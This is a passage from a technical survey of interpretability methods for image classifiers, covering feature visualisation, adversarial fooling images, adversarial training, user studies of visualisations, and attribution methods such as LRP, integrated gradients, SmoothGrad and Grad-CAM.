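Nguyen and his co-authors also repeated the Oxford search, since the 2013 paper gives no scores for its class images. They could raise the probability to 99.99% while the pictures remained mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty on the pixels made the pictures easier to recognise and slightly lowered the probability. They maximised the probability P_c instead of the score S_c, so this wasn't an exact replication, but it shows that the network's confidence doesn't measure how good a class image is.

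Adding the fooling pictures to the training data as a 1001st class helped on ImageNet, where the median probability reached by new fooling pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable evolved pictures into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the picture generator. On handwritten digits, even 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

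### Why the search finds noise

Small perturbations can change a classifier's output largely because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 input values of an ImageNet crop, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, although no single change is visible. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. ConvNets are not linear, but they behave almost linearly over short distances, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers have the same weakness. Theorists are still studying the problem, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

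Training also does little to determine how the network behaves on noise. A classifier learns to divide all possible images among its classes, with no option for "none of these", and photographs fill only a tiny part of each class's region. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a search can find images in such a region that are far from both the boundary with other classes and any photograph. A model that also estimated how probable an image is could discount the label there, but an ordinary classifier makes no such estimate.

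The network's architecture affects how the noise looks. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its successive positions overlap by one pixel, so the pixels along a row belong alternately to one position and to two. A signal sent back through the filter tends to alternate in strength too, and gradient ascent adds this alternation to the image at every step. *Feature Visualization* identifies strided convolutions and pooling as an important source of the fine patterns in unconstrained images, though its authors say they don't fully understand these patterns.

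The 2013 penalty on ‖I‖² doesn't target these fine patterns. The later constraints do, each in its own way.

### Penalising fine detail

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, introduced a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels while working on a related problem. They took the values Φ₀ that a photograph produces in one layer and searched for other images that produce nearly the same values:

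minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

R_α is the sum of the pixel values raised to the sixth power, which keeps them within a normal range. R_V is called total variation:

R_V(x) = Σ_ij ((x_{i,j+1} − x_ij)² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_ij)²)^(β/2)

Adding a total variation penalty makes the search favour broader patterns. For example, the four-pixel rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both have a squared size of 4, so the 2013 penalty is the same for both. With β = 2, the total variation is 12 for the first row and 4 for the second.

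The exponent β sets the penalty on sharp edges. With β = 1, a rise from 0 to 4 adds 4 to the penalty, whether it happens in a single jump or in four steps of 1. With β = 2, the single jump adds 16 and the four steps still add 4. The lower exponent therefore allows sharper edges, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it also left isolated spikes in reconstructions from networks with pooling. Raising β to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the image.

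Several layers kept enough information for a nearly photographic reconstruction. From the 1000 class scores alone, the search gave several different pictures with practically the same scores. The extended version, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), replaced the distance between layer values with the activation of a single unit. This is the 2013 search with a better penalty, which maximises S_c(I) minus a multiple of R_α and R_V.

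Yosinski and colleagues put the constraint into the update instead of the objective. After each step uphill, an operation r makes the image a little more regular:

I ← r(I + η ∇a(I))

where a is the activation of the chosen unit and η the step size. One of their operations is a slight blur, which they applied only every few steps to save time. Two others set pixels to zero, either because their values are small or because they contribute little to the activation. The search can then leave empty areas empty instead of filling the whole picture with weak patterns. Combining these operations with a gradual shrinking of all values worked better than any one of them, and the team chose the strengths by trying random combinations and looking at the results.

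Their software showed that optimised pictures can reveal a response that is not apparent from the photographs that activate a feature map most. One feature map in the fifth layer responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and its top nine photographs contained no flowers. The optimised pictures partly showed flowers, and the feature map did respond to flowers on a blanket in another photograph.

Blurring, like total variation with a high exponent, weakens real edges along with the noise. Later versions used a filter that smooths flat areas and preserves edges, but any penalty on fine detail makes the pictures less informative about units that respond to fine detail.

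### Random shifts and Fourier coordinates

Google engineers used a constraint that doesn't mention smoothness at all. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, published pictures of bananas and other classes made with the requirement that neighbouring pixels be correlated, as in photographs. Their work also introduced random shifts of the image during the search, often called jitter. In effect, the search then maximises an average:

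arg max E_τ[S_c(τ(I))]

where τ is a small random shift and E_τ the average over such shifts.

A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid scores poorly on this average. For example, if a linear score has weights (1, −1, 1, −1), an image with the same values scores 4, but shifting it by one pixel, with wraparound, gives −4, so the average is 0. A broader pattern of four 1s followed by four −1s, scored with matching weights, scores 8 unshifted and 4 after a one-pixel shift. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested jitter on the "tree frog" unit of the 2012 network and obtained larger and crisper structures.

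In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added small rotations and changes of scale, and changed the coordinates in which the search moves. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and in photographs the slow waves are much stronger than the fast ones. They wrote each frequency component as s_k z_k, with s_k set to its typical strength in photographs, and optimised z_k instead of the pixels. If g_k is the gradient for component k, one step of plain gradient ascent changes that component of the image by

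s_k · (η s_k g_k) = η s_k² g_k

A wave with a tenth of the typical strength therefore grows a hundred times more slowly from the same gradient. They treated colour similarly, because the three colour values of a pixel usually rise and fall together.

Each published picture took 2560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees at every step. The step rule was Adam, which adjusts the size of each component's step, so the factor of a hundred doesn't apply exactly.

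Changing the coordinates changes the path of the search but not which images score highest. In principle, a long enough search would arrive at the same noise. In practice, the search had not finished after any number of steps the researchers tried, and the new coordinates reduced fine patterns even with every other constraint removed. They could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different pictures.

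They also made several pictures of the same unit at once and rewarded differences between them. In a single picture, one unit seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture. Other units responded to a mix of unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars.

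A further step is to fix the strength of every wave. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, gave each frequency the average magnitude it has in natural photographs and let the search alter only the phases φ, which determine where the crests of the waves fall:

I = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), maximising S_c over φ

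F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and r holds the fixed magnitudes. The search can no longer amplify fast waves, and there is no penalty strength to tune. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes ‖I‖, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009. The drawback is that every picture has the frequency content of an average photograph, even for a class such as a honeycomb, whose photographs may be far from average.

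### Learned generators and the trade-off

The constraints so far are simple rules about pixels. A stronger one comes from a second network that has learned what images look like. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trained a network to turn the values of a layer back into a picture, so that the network picked up knowledge of natural images from its training and didn't need a hand-made penalty. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, combined such a generator G with activation maximisation. The search adjusts a code z, and the generator turns the code into the image:

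arg max S_c(G(z)) − λ‖z‖²

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator to the generator's input code. This rules out noise that would strongly activate the classifier but that the generator can't produce. The resulting images are far more realistic than those made with pixel penalties.

More realistic class images are harder to interpret as evidence of what a network has learned. The Google team found that one network's pictures of dumbbells included a muscular arm, and suggested that its training images might never have shown a dumbbell without one. That inference is reasonable when the only added constraint is that neighbouring pixels should be similar, because such a constraint can't produce an arm. If a generator trained on photographs had produced the same picture, the arm might have come from the generator, which would also have learned to associate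 dumbbells with arms.

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. With no constraint, the search returns adversarial noise. Under the strongest constraint, it can only choose among existing photographs, and a viewer can't separate what excites a unit from what usually appears beside it. As the constraint gets stronger, the picture becomes more legible, but more of it comes from the constraint. Even simple penalties aren't neutral, because someone has to choose their form and strength, usually by what looks good. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-made constraints may introduce bias from outside the model. It also criticises methods that guide a modern image generator with a text prompt, because reducing an image to words loses information, and it proposes EnergyDPS as a replacement.

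### Training against adversarial examples

The alternative is to change the classifier so that the search needs less help. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit network. When they also generated adversarial values for the inner layers, and only then, its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for similar networks with ordinary regularisation. The search took too much computation to be practical for large networks at the time.

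The later standard form, adversarial training, puts the search inside the training objective:

min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y)

For each training image x with label y, an inner search finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss L most. The training program then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image.

Suppose two classes differ in the brightness of a large patch, by 0.5, and in a faint speckle, by 0.02 at each of thousands of pixels. Ordinary training uses both cues, because the speckle, added up over all those pixels, predicts the label well. If the inner search may change every pixel by 0.05, it can turn one class's speckle into the other's but can only slightly weaken the patch. A network trained with this search therefore learns to depend on the patch, and the gradient of its class score points towards more patch rather than more speckle.

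In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated images of recognisable objects by plain gradient ascent on the class score of an adversarially trained network, with no smoothness penalty and no generator. They also used the same network to fill in missing parts of photographs and sharpen blurred ones.

The search for these class images started from random images drawn from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class, so the starting point already had roughly the right colours and layout. The resulting pictures are evidence only about the network that produced them. A network with ordinary training may depend on the speckle, and a legible class image from its adversarially trained counterpart is not evidence either way.

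### Do the pictures help people?

Until 2020, researchers mostly judged visualisations of inner units by looking at them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these visualisations help people predict how strongly a unit will respond to an image. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, either synthetic images made by the method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs that strongly activate the map. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated it.

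Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. When they had only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Both experts and lay people did better with photographs.

Synthetic pictures therefore give information about a unit, but less than the photographs that the experimenters included as a simple baseline. The task suited photographs, because participants were also judging photographs and could succeed by matching general appearance. It also used only images that activated the unit strongly or weakly, leaving out the large middle range.

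Defenders of synthetic pictures argue that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, whereas a photograph also contains whatever happens to accompany the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) examined this claim with a second test, which was harder to pass by matching images. They showed participants a photograph with a square covering one of two places and asked which position changed the unit's activation more. Without reference images, participants were right about 60% of the time. Synthetic pictures raised this only to roughly 67%, and photographs and other simple alternatives did about as well, so the claimed advantage did not appear.

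### Do synthetic pictures take the same path?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the network rather than human viewers. If a synthetic picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units between input and output as a photograph of a cat.

They made synthetic pictures for the output units of Inception-V1, a 2014 ConvNet, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. Output units suit the test because we know what each should respond to. For every layer, they ranked the activations caused by two images and computed the correlation between the rankings. They then rescaled the correlation so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

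In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between synthetic pictures and photographs of the same class was close to 0. A synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Some difference in the lowest layers is harmless, since a picture can show a cat without having a photograph's fine texture. A difference in the middle layers is more troubling, because those layers are usually said to detect parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should contain those parts. The late rise is weak reassurance, because the search had increased the activation of an output unit, and the layers just below it have to produce that activation. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural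 images. The evidence is strong for this method and network, though the test compares overall patterns of activity and doesn't trace which connections produce them. They present passing the test as a necessary condition, so a method that passes could still produce misleading pictures.

### How little a maximum reveals

The second argument in *Don't trust your eyes* applies to any method that shows the inputs at which a unit responds most or least. Let f be the unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a function of an image with d input values. Suppose a perfect search finds the images that maximise and minimise f, and the value of f for each. The argument concerns how well someone with this information can predict f for a new image.

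It is always possible to guess the midpoint between the minimum and maximum, which gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that without further knowledge, no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any prediction rule and any function f, there is another function f′ with the same maximum and minimum in the same places, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for at least one input.

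An example with a single pixel x between 0 and 1 shows why. The functions x, x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ are all 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a search for the extremes gives the same answer for each. At x = 0.5 their values are 0.5, about 0.001 and about 0.999. Knowing that the function never decreases doesn't help to tell them apart, because that is true of all three.

The result holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimise error on data, for functions made of flat pieces, and for convex functions, which curve only upwards. For these functions, there is no guaranteed way to tell even whether a new value is nearer the maximum or the minimum. If there is a known, low limit on how fast the function can change, one can tell which is nearer but still can't predict the value exactly.

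Two points determine a linear function of one pixel, but the maximum and minimum don't determine a linear function of two. If f = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2, with a and both pixels between 0 and 1, the maximum is always at (1, 1) and the minimum at (0, 0). The value at (1, 0) is a, which could be 0.1 or 0.9, so the extremes reveal the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the pictures can still be informative. It concerns the worst function consistent with the picture, and the units of trained networks may usually be better behaved. The 82% result in the first human test shows that people can often predict something from the pictures, although the test asked only about the easy cases at both ends. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with photographs and other methods.

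Feature visualisations can also be manipulated. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) show that someone who can change the model can replace a unit's visualisation with a largely unrelated one while keeping the model's behaviour on ordinary images nearly the same.

### What people use it for now

Researchers have shifted from studying single units to studying combinations of them. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that photographs which excite a random combination of units have as much in common as those which excite one unit. Olah and his co-authors later found that random combinations were interpretable less often than single units, but units that respond to both cats and cars gave researchers another reason to study combinations. Many researchers now define a feature as a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination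 of its units.

Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few features at a time. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to features found in this way. It combines the 2013 penalty on squared pixel values, the 2014 penalty on total variation, and random transformations of the image at each step, like those used from 2015 to 2017.

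Other work on the same kind of feature relies on photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Features in the early layers often respond to only one or a few patches, so a whole photograph doesn't show which part activated them. The study therefore displays the patches that activate each feature most strongly. These patches keep the advantage photographs had in the human tests and leave out some of the surroundings that make photographs ambiguous.

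Bareeva and colleagues list further uses of maximally activating inputs, whether synthetic or natural. Researchers use them to generate written descriptions of features, to find units linked to undesirable behaviour and to detect backdoors, which are hidden responses planted in a model. Researchers also use such inputs with data other than photographs, including time series.

Neuroscientists apply the search to models of the brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a model that predicts, from a trained network's activations, how small regions of the human visual system respond in an fMRI scanner. The search then produces images that should excite a chosen region. Earlier work used a similar approach to drive cells in area V4 of the macaque visual system. The high responses are only predictions, which researchers can test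 by showing the images to a person or an animal and measuring the brain's response.

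## 2015 to 2026: from saliency maps to attribution methods

While feature visualisation grew out of the class image, other researchers worked on the Oxford paper's second method, the saliency map. A saliency map shows how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Attribution methods, which appeared from 2015, divide the score among the pixels as positive and negative contributions. Researchers also criticised the 2013 map for going blank where the score has levelled off, looking noisy, and separating classes poorly. They developed a separate remedy for each problem, and most of the remedies still use the gradient.

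### From sensitivity to contribution

The 2013 map ranks pixels by how sensitive the class score is to each one, not by how much each one contributes to the score. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compare the pixels to investments. An investment with a higher return per dollar can still account for less of the final capital if less money went into it.

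An investment's contribution is the amount put in times the return on each dollar. For a pixel, the same calculation multiplies its value by its derivative:

R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

This is called gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the two-pixel example, the gradient at (3, 1) is (2, −3), and multiplying it by the input gives contributions of (6, −3).

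These contributions add up to the score of 3 because the example network adds no constants, so doubling the image doubles the score. The products add up to the score exactly in any ReLU network without such constants. Real ConvNets usually have them, in the form of biases, and the products then leave part of the score unexplained.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the pictures sharper, which was the original reason for doing it. However, some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a black-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value zero is also zero in the product, however large its gradient. If zero represents black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. In the Oxford network, zero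 represented the average training photograph, so pixels that matched the average would disappear instead.

### Passing the score back layer by layer

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had already proposed another way of dividing the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the score as a quantity called relevance, which each layer hands down to the one below without changing the total. The basic procedure has these steps:

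1. Run the network forward and give the chosen output unit a relevance equal to its score.
2. For each unit j with relevance R_j, compute what every unit i below it added to its input, z_ij = x_i · w_ij, and the total input z_j.
3. Send unit i the share (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.
4. Add up the shares that reach each unit, and repeat the last two steps down to the pixels.

In the two-pixel example, the relevances of h1, h2 and h3 are their contributions to the score of 3, which are 4, −1 and 0. The input to h1 was 3 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, a total of 2, so its relevance of 4 splits into 6 for the first pixel and −2 for the second. The relevance of h2, −1, goes entirely to the second pixel. The pixel relevances are therefore (6, −3), the same as gradient times input.

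Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that a division of relevance can keep the total constant without being meaningful. If relevance were divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, h1 in the top layer of the example would get 2.4 and h2 would get 0.6. These add up to 3, but h2 gets positive relevance even though it lowered the score.

The basic rule also produces enormous shares when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because z_j is then close to zero. One remedy adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which loses a little relevance at each step. Another divides relevance among the positive and negative inputs separately, with weights α and β that add up to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive inputs receive relevance, so the two-pixel example gives (3, 0). This keeps the total at 3 but no longer shows the second pixel's negative effect.

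LRP doesn't need derivatives, so it also works on classifiers that contain sudden jumps. Bach and colleagues tested it on an older type of classifier with such a jump. They trained it to detect polygons in small image tiles, using labels that recorded only whether a tile contained a polygon. In the resulting map, pixels near polygons had positive values and pixels near circles had slightly negative ones.

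### When the two methods give the same answer

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient times input in networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, provided that the denominator z_j includes the biases. Ancona and colleagues derived this from a more general result. They showed that the version of LRP with ε, when ε is negligible, equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which f(z)/z replaces the derivative f′(z) at each nonlinear function f.

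For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are identical, because both are 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. For tanh at z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is only 0.07. The difference is larger for the sigmoid near z = 0, because the function equals 0.5 there. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the derivative is 0.25. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with sigmoid units concentrated the attribution on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful maps.

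Bach and colleagues had argued that the gradient at the photograph can't explain the score, because a function's slope at a point has no direct relation to its value there. In a ReLU network without biases, however, the products of gradient and input add up to the score. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) restates that the basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Agreement between the two maps therefore isn't independent evidence for either. The other LRP rules can give different maps, as (3, 0) shows.

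### Where the score has levelled off

Consider a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. The basic LRP rule assigns the entire score to the constant 1 and nothing to x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar failure in a network trained on DNA sequences. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the example they show, gradient times input misses GATA.

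Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a condition that such cases violate. If an input differs from a reference input in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients on the way from a reference image x′, called the baseline, to the photograph x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

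The integral is the average derivative along a straight line between the two images. In practice, a program computes it in four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Make a series of images that change in equal steps from the baseline to the photograph.
3. Compute the gradient at each image and average the results.
4. Multiply the average at each pixel by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.

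For the levelled-off function with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in f.

This agreement is an example of completeness. For any network whose output is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Completeness can also be used to check the numerical calculation. With 20 steps, the example gives 0.9 instead of 1, and with 300 steps it gives 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the true integral, and they recommend adding steps if the total is too far from F(x) − F(x′).

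DeepLIFT, introduced in *Not Just a Black Box*, also uses a reference input but needs only one backward pass. It compares each unit's output with its output for the reference and, in effect, replaces the derivative at a ReLU with the change in output divided by the change in input. For the levelled-off function, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and the attribution is again 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually comes close to integrated gradients, but not in networks that multiply units' outputs together.

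DeepLIFT and some forms of LRP can also give different answers for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues use these two:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g always give the same output, which is 1 at x = (3, 1). Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g if the biases are left out of the denominators. If they are included, LRP equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both, but these values add up to 2 instead of 1. So LRP's treatment of the biases determines whether its result depends on how the network is built.

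Integrated gradients also helped to find a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### The baseline is a choice

An attribution from integrated gradients is relative to the baseline. In the two-pixel example, the path from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1) never switches a ReLU on or off, so the average gradient is (2, −3) and the attribution is (6, −3), as before. The image (2, 3) also has a score of 0. If it is the baseline instead, the gradient is (−3, 2) for the first third of the path to (3, 1) and (2, −3) for the rest, so the attribution is about (0.33, 2.67).

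| Method at (3, 1) | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, or basic LRP | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 3) | 0.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Setting one pixel at a time to zero | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The second pixel counts against the class in one integrated-gradients row and accounts for most of the score in the other. Both rows are correct because they use different baselines. The pixel is brighter than in a black image, which lowers the class score, but darker than in the baseline (2, 3), which raises it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of attributions their meaning. That meaning also depends on the baseline, so a map published without its baseline is hard to interpret.

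Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline image that scores near zero and contains no signal. A photograph of a microscope, subtly altered to score zero for "elephant", would fail the second requirement because its own features would show up in the map. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify, and the researchers prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly. However, black can itself be a feature. The pixels of a black ball don't differ from a black baseline, so they get no attribution, just as with gradient times input.

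Attributions can be averaged over several baselines to avoid relying on one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the corresponding form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. Averaging over the two baselines in the table gives about (3.17, −0.17). The result still depends on which set of images is chosen as baselines.

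The straight path is also a choice, though a better justified one. Any path from the baseline to the photograph gives complete attributions if no pixel's value reverses direction along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, of these paths, only the straight one always gives two pixels equal attributions when they play the same role and have the same values. Other methods also meet this condition if averages over several paths are allowed. For the function min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1. A method from economics, which raises the inputs one after another and averages over every possible order, assigns 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

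Any method that gives each pixel a single number is also limited in how well it can predict the effect of removing different groups of pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that, unless the network behaves linearly, none of the methods they studied can produce attributions that, for groups of every size, add up to the change in score when the whole group is set to zero. In the two-pixel example, (6, −3) correctly predicts the effect of removing both pixels, but removing the first alone lowers the score by 1, not 6.

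They also measured how close the methods come, using 100 random groups of each size for each of about a thousand inputs per dataset. Removing one pixel at a time gave the best attributions for small groups, but its advantage shrank as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at capturing the joint effect of many pixels. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the effect.

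### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the bright pixels scattered across many gradient maps. Either these pixels matter to the network, or the derivatives fluctuate so sharply with small changes to the image that the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the gradients at similar images.

They tested the second explanation by moving a photograph slightly in a random direction, so little that a person couldn't see the change and the network still gave the correct label. The derivatives for the colours of a single pixel nevertheless changed considerably along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph:

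M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), where every ε is fresh random noise with standard deviation σ

Here M_c is the input gradient. Noise at 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and averaging more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on photographs with a uniform background. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows the correct map.

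The fluctuating derivatives show that a gradient map can be unstable, but they don't rule out the first explanation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, which gives the gradient of a different function, the score averaged over all those copies. In the two-pixel example, the gradient at (3, 2.9) is (2, −3). With noise of standard deviation 1, nearly half the copies have a brighter second pixel, where the gradient is (−3, 2), and the average is near (−0.4, −0.6). Brightening the first pixel slightly would raise the actual score, but the smoothed map gives that pixel a negative value.

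Adversarial examples are another reason to take the scattered pixels seriously, because faint changes spread across a photograph can alter its label. The unsmoothed gradient is more useful for finding out what would fool the network, though the smoothed map may be preferable for learning which features generally matter in a photograph and slight variations of it.

SmoothGrad can also introduce noise into its maps. If a pixel is completely black, about half its noisy copies have values below black, which no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that almost every SmoothGrad map contains noise from such out-of-range values, in a proportion as high as 12.62%.

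The way a map is displayed also affects how noisy it looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and scaling the brightness to them can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile.

### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for each class should highlight the matching animal. Smilkov and colleagues compared methods on such photographs by subtracting the map for one class from the map for the other. Guided backpropagation separated the two animals least well, and the researchers left the reason as an open question.

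*Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju and colleagues, improves the separation by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there respond to whole objects or large parts of them, as Zeiler and Fergus had seen, but still record roughly where in the photograph the response occurred. Let A^k be feature map k, with Z positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight:

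α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and removes negative values:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a network has two 2-by-2 feature maps. The first, (4, 0; 0, 0), responds to a cat at the top left, and the second, (0, 0; 0, 2), to a dog at the bottom right. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is (2, 0; 0, −2), and the ReLU keeps only the 2 at the top left. The feature maps are the same for "dog", but if its weights are −0.5 and 1, the sum is (−2, 0; 0, 2), and the ReLU keeps only the 2 at the bottom right.

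Without the ReLU, Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input, computed on feature maps instead of pixels, except that it averages the gradient over positions before multiplying. If the network averages each feature map and then computes a weighted sum, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging doesn't change it. The values before the ReLU then add up to the class score, apart from a constant. In other networks, a feature might count for the class at the top of the picture and against it at the bottom. The two gradients could cancel, and the feature would disappear from the map.

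Working in a late layer makes the map coarse. In VGG-16, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the enlarged map consists of soft blobs. It can show that a cat's head mattered, but not whether the network used the ears or the whiskers.

Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to a Grad-CAM map by enlarging it to the size of the photograph and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Grad-CAM supplies the region and most of the dependence on the class, while guided backpropagation supplies the edges and textures within that region. Only the Grad-CAM map was designed to distinguish classes, so sharp whiskers in the combined image do not show that whiskers decided the label. Guided backpropagation's pictures change little when random weights replace the trained ones, and the fine lines in Guided Grad-CAM share this weakness.

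### First-order attribution in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply these methods to systems other than image classifiers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, for instance in a video game. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use attribution maps to track what agents rely on during training. They mainly use LRP and repeat key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that alters the input.

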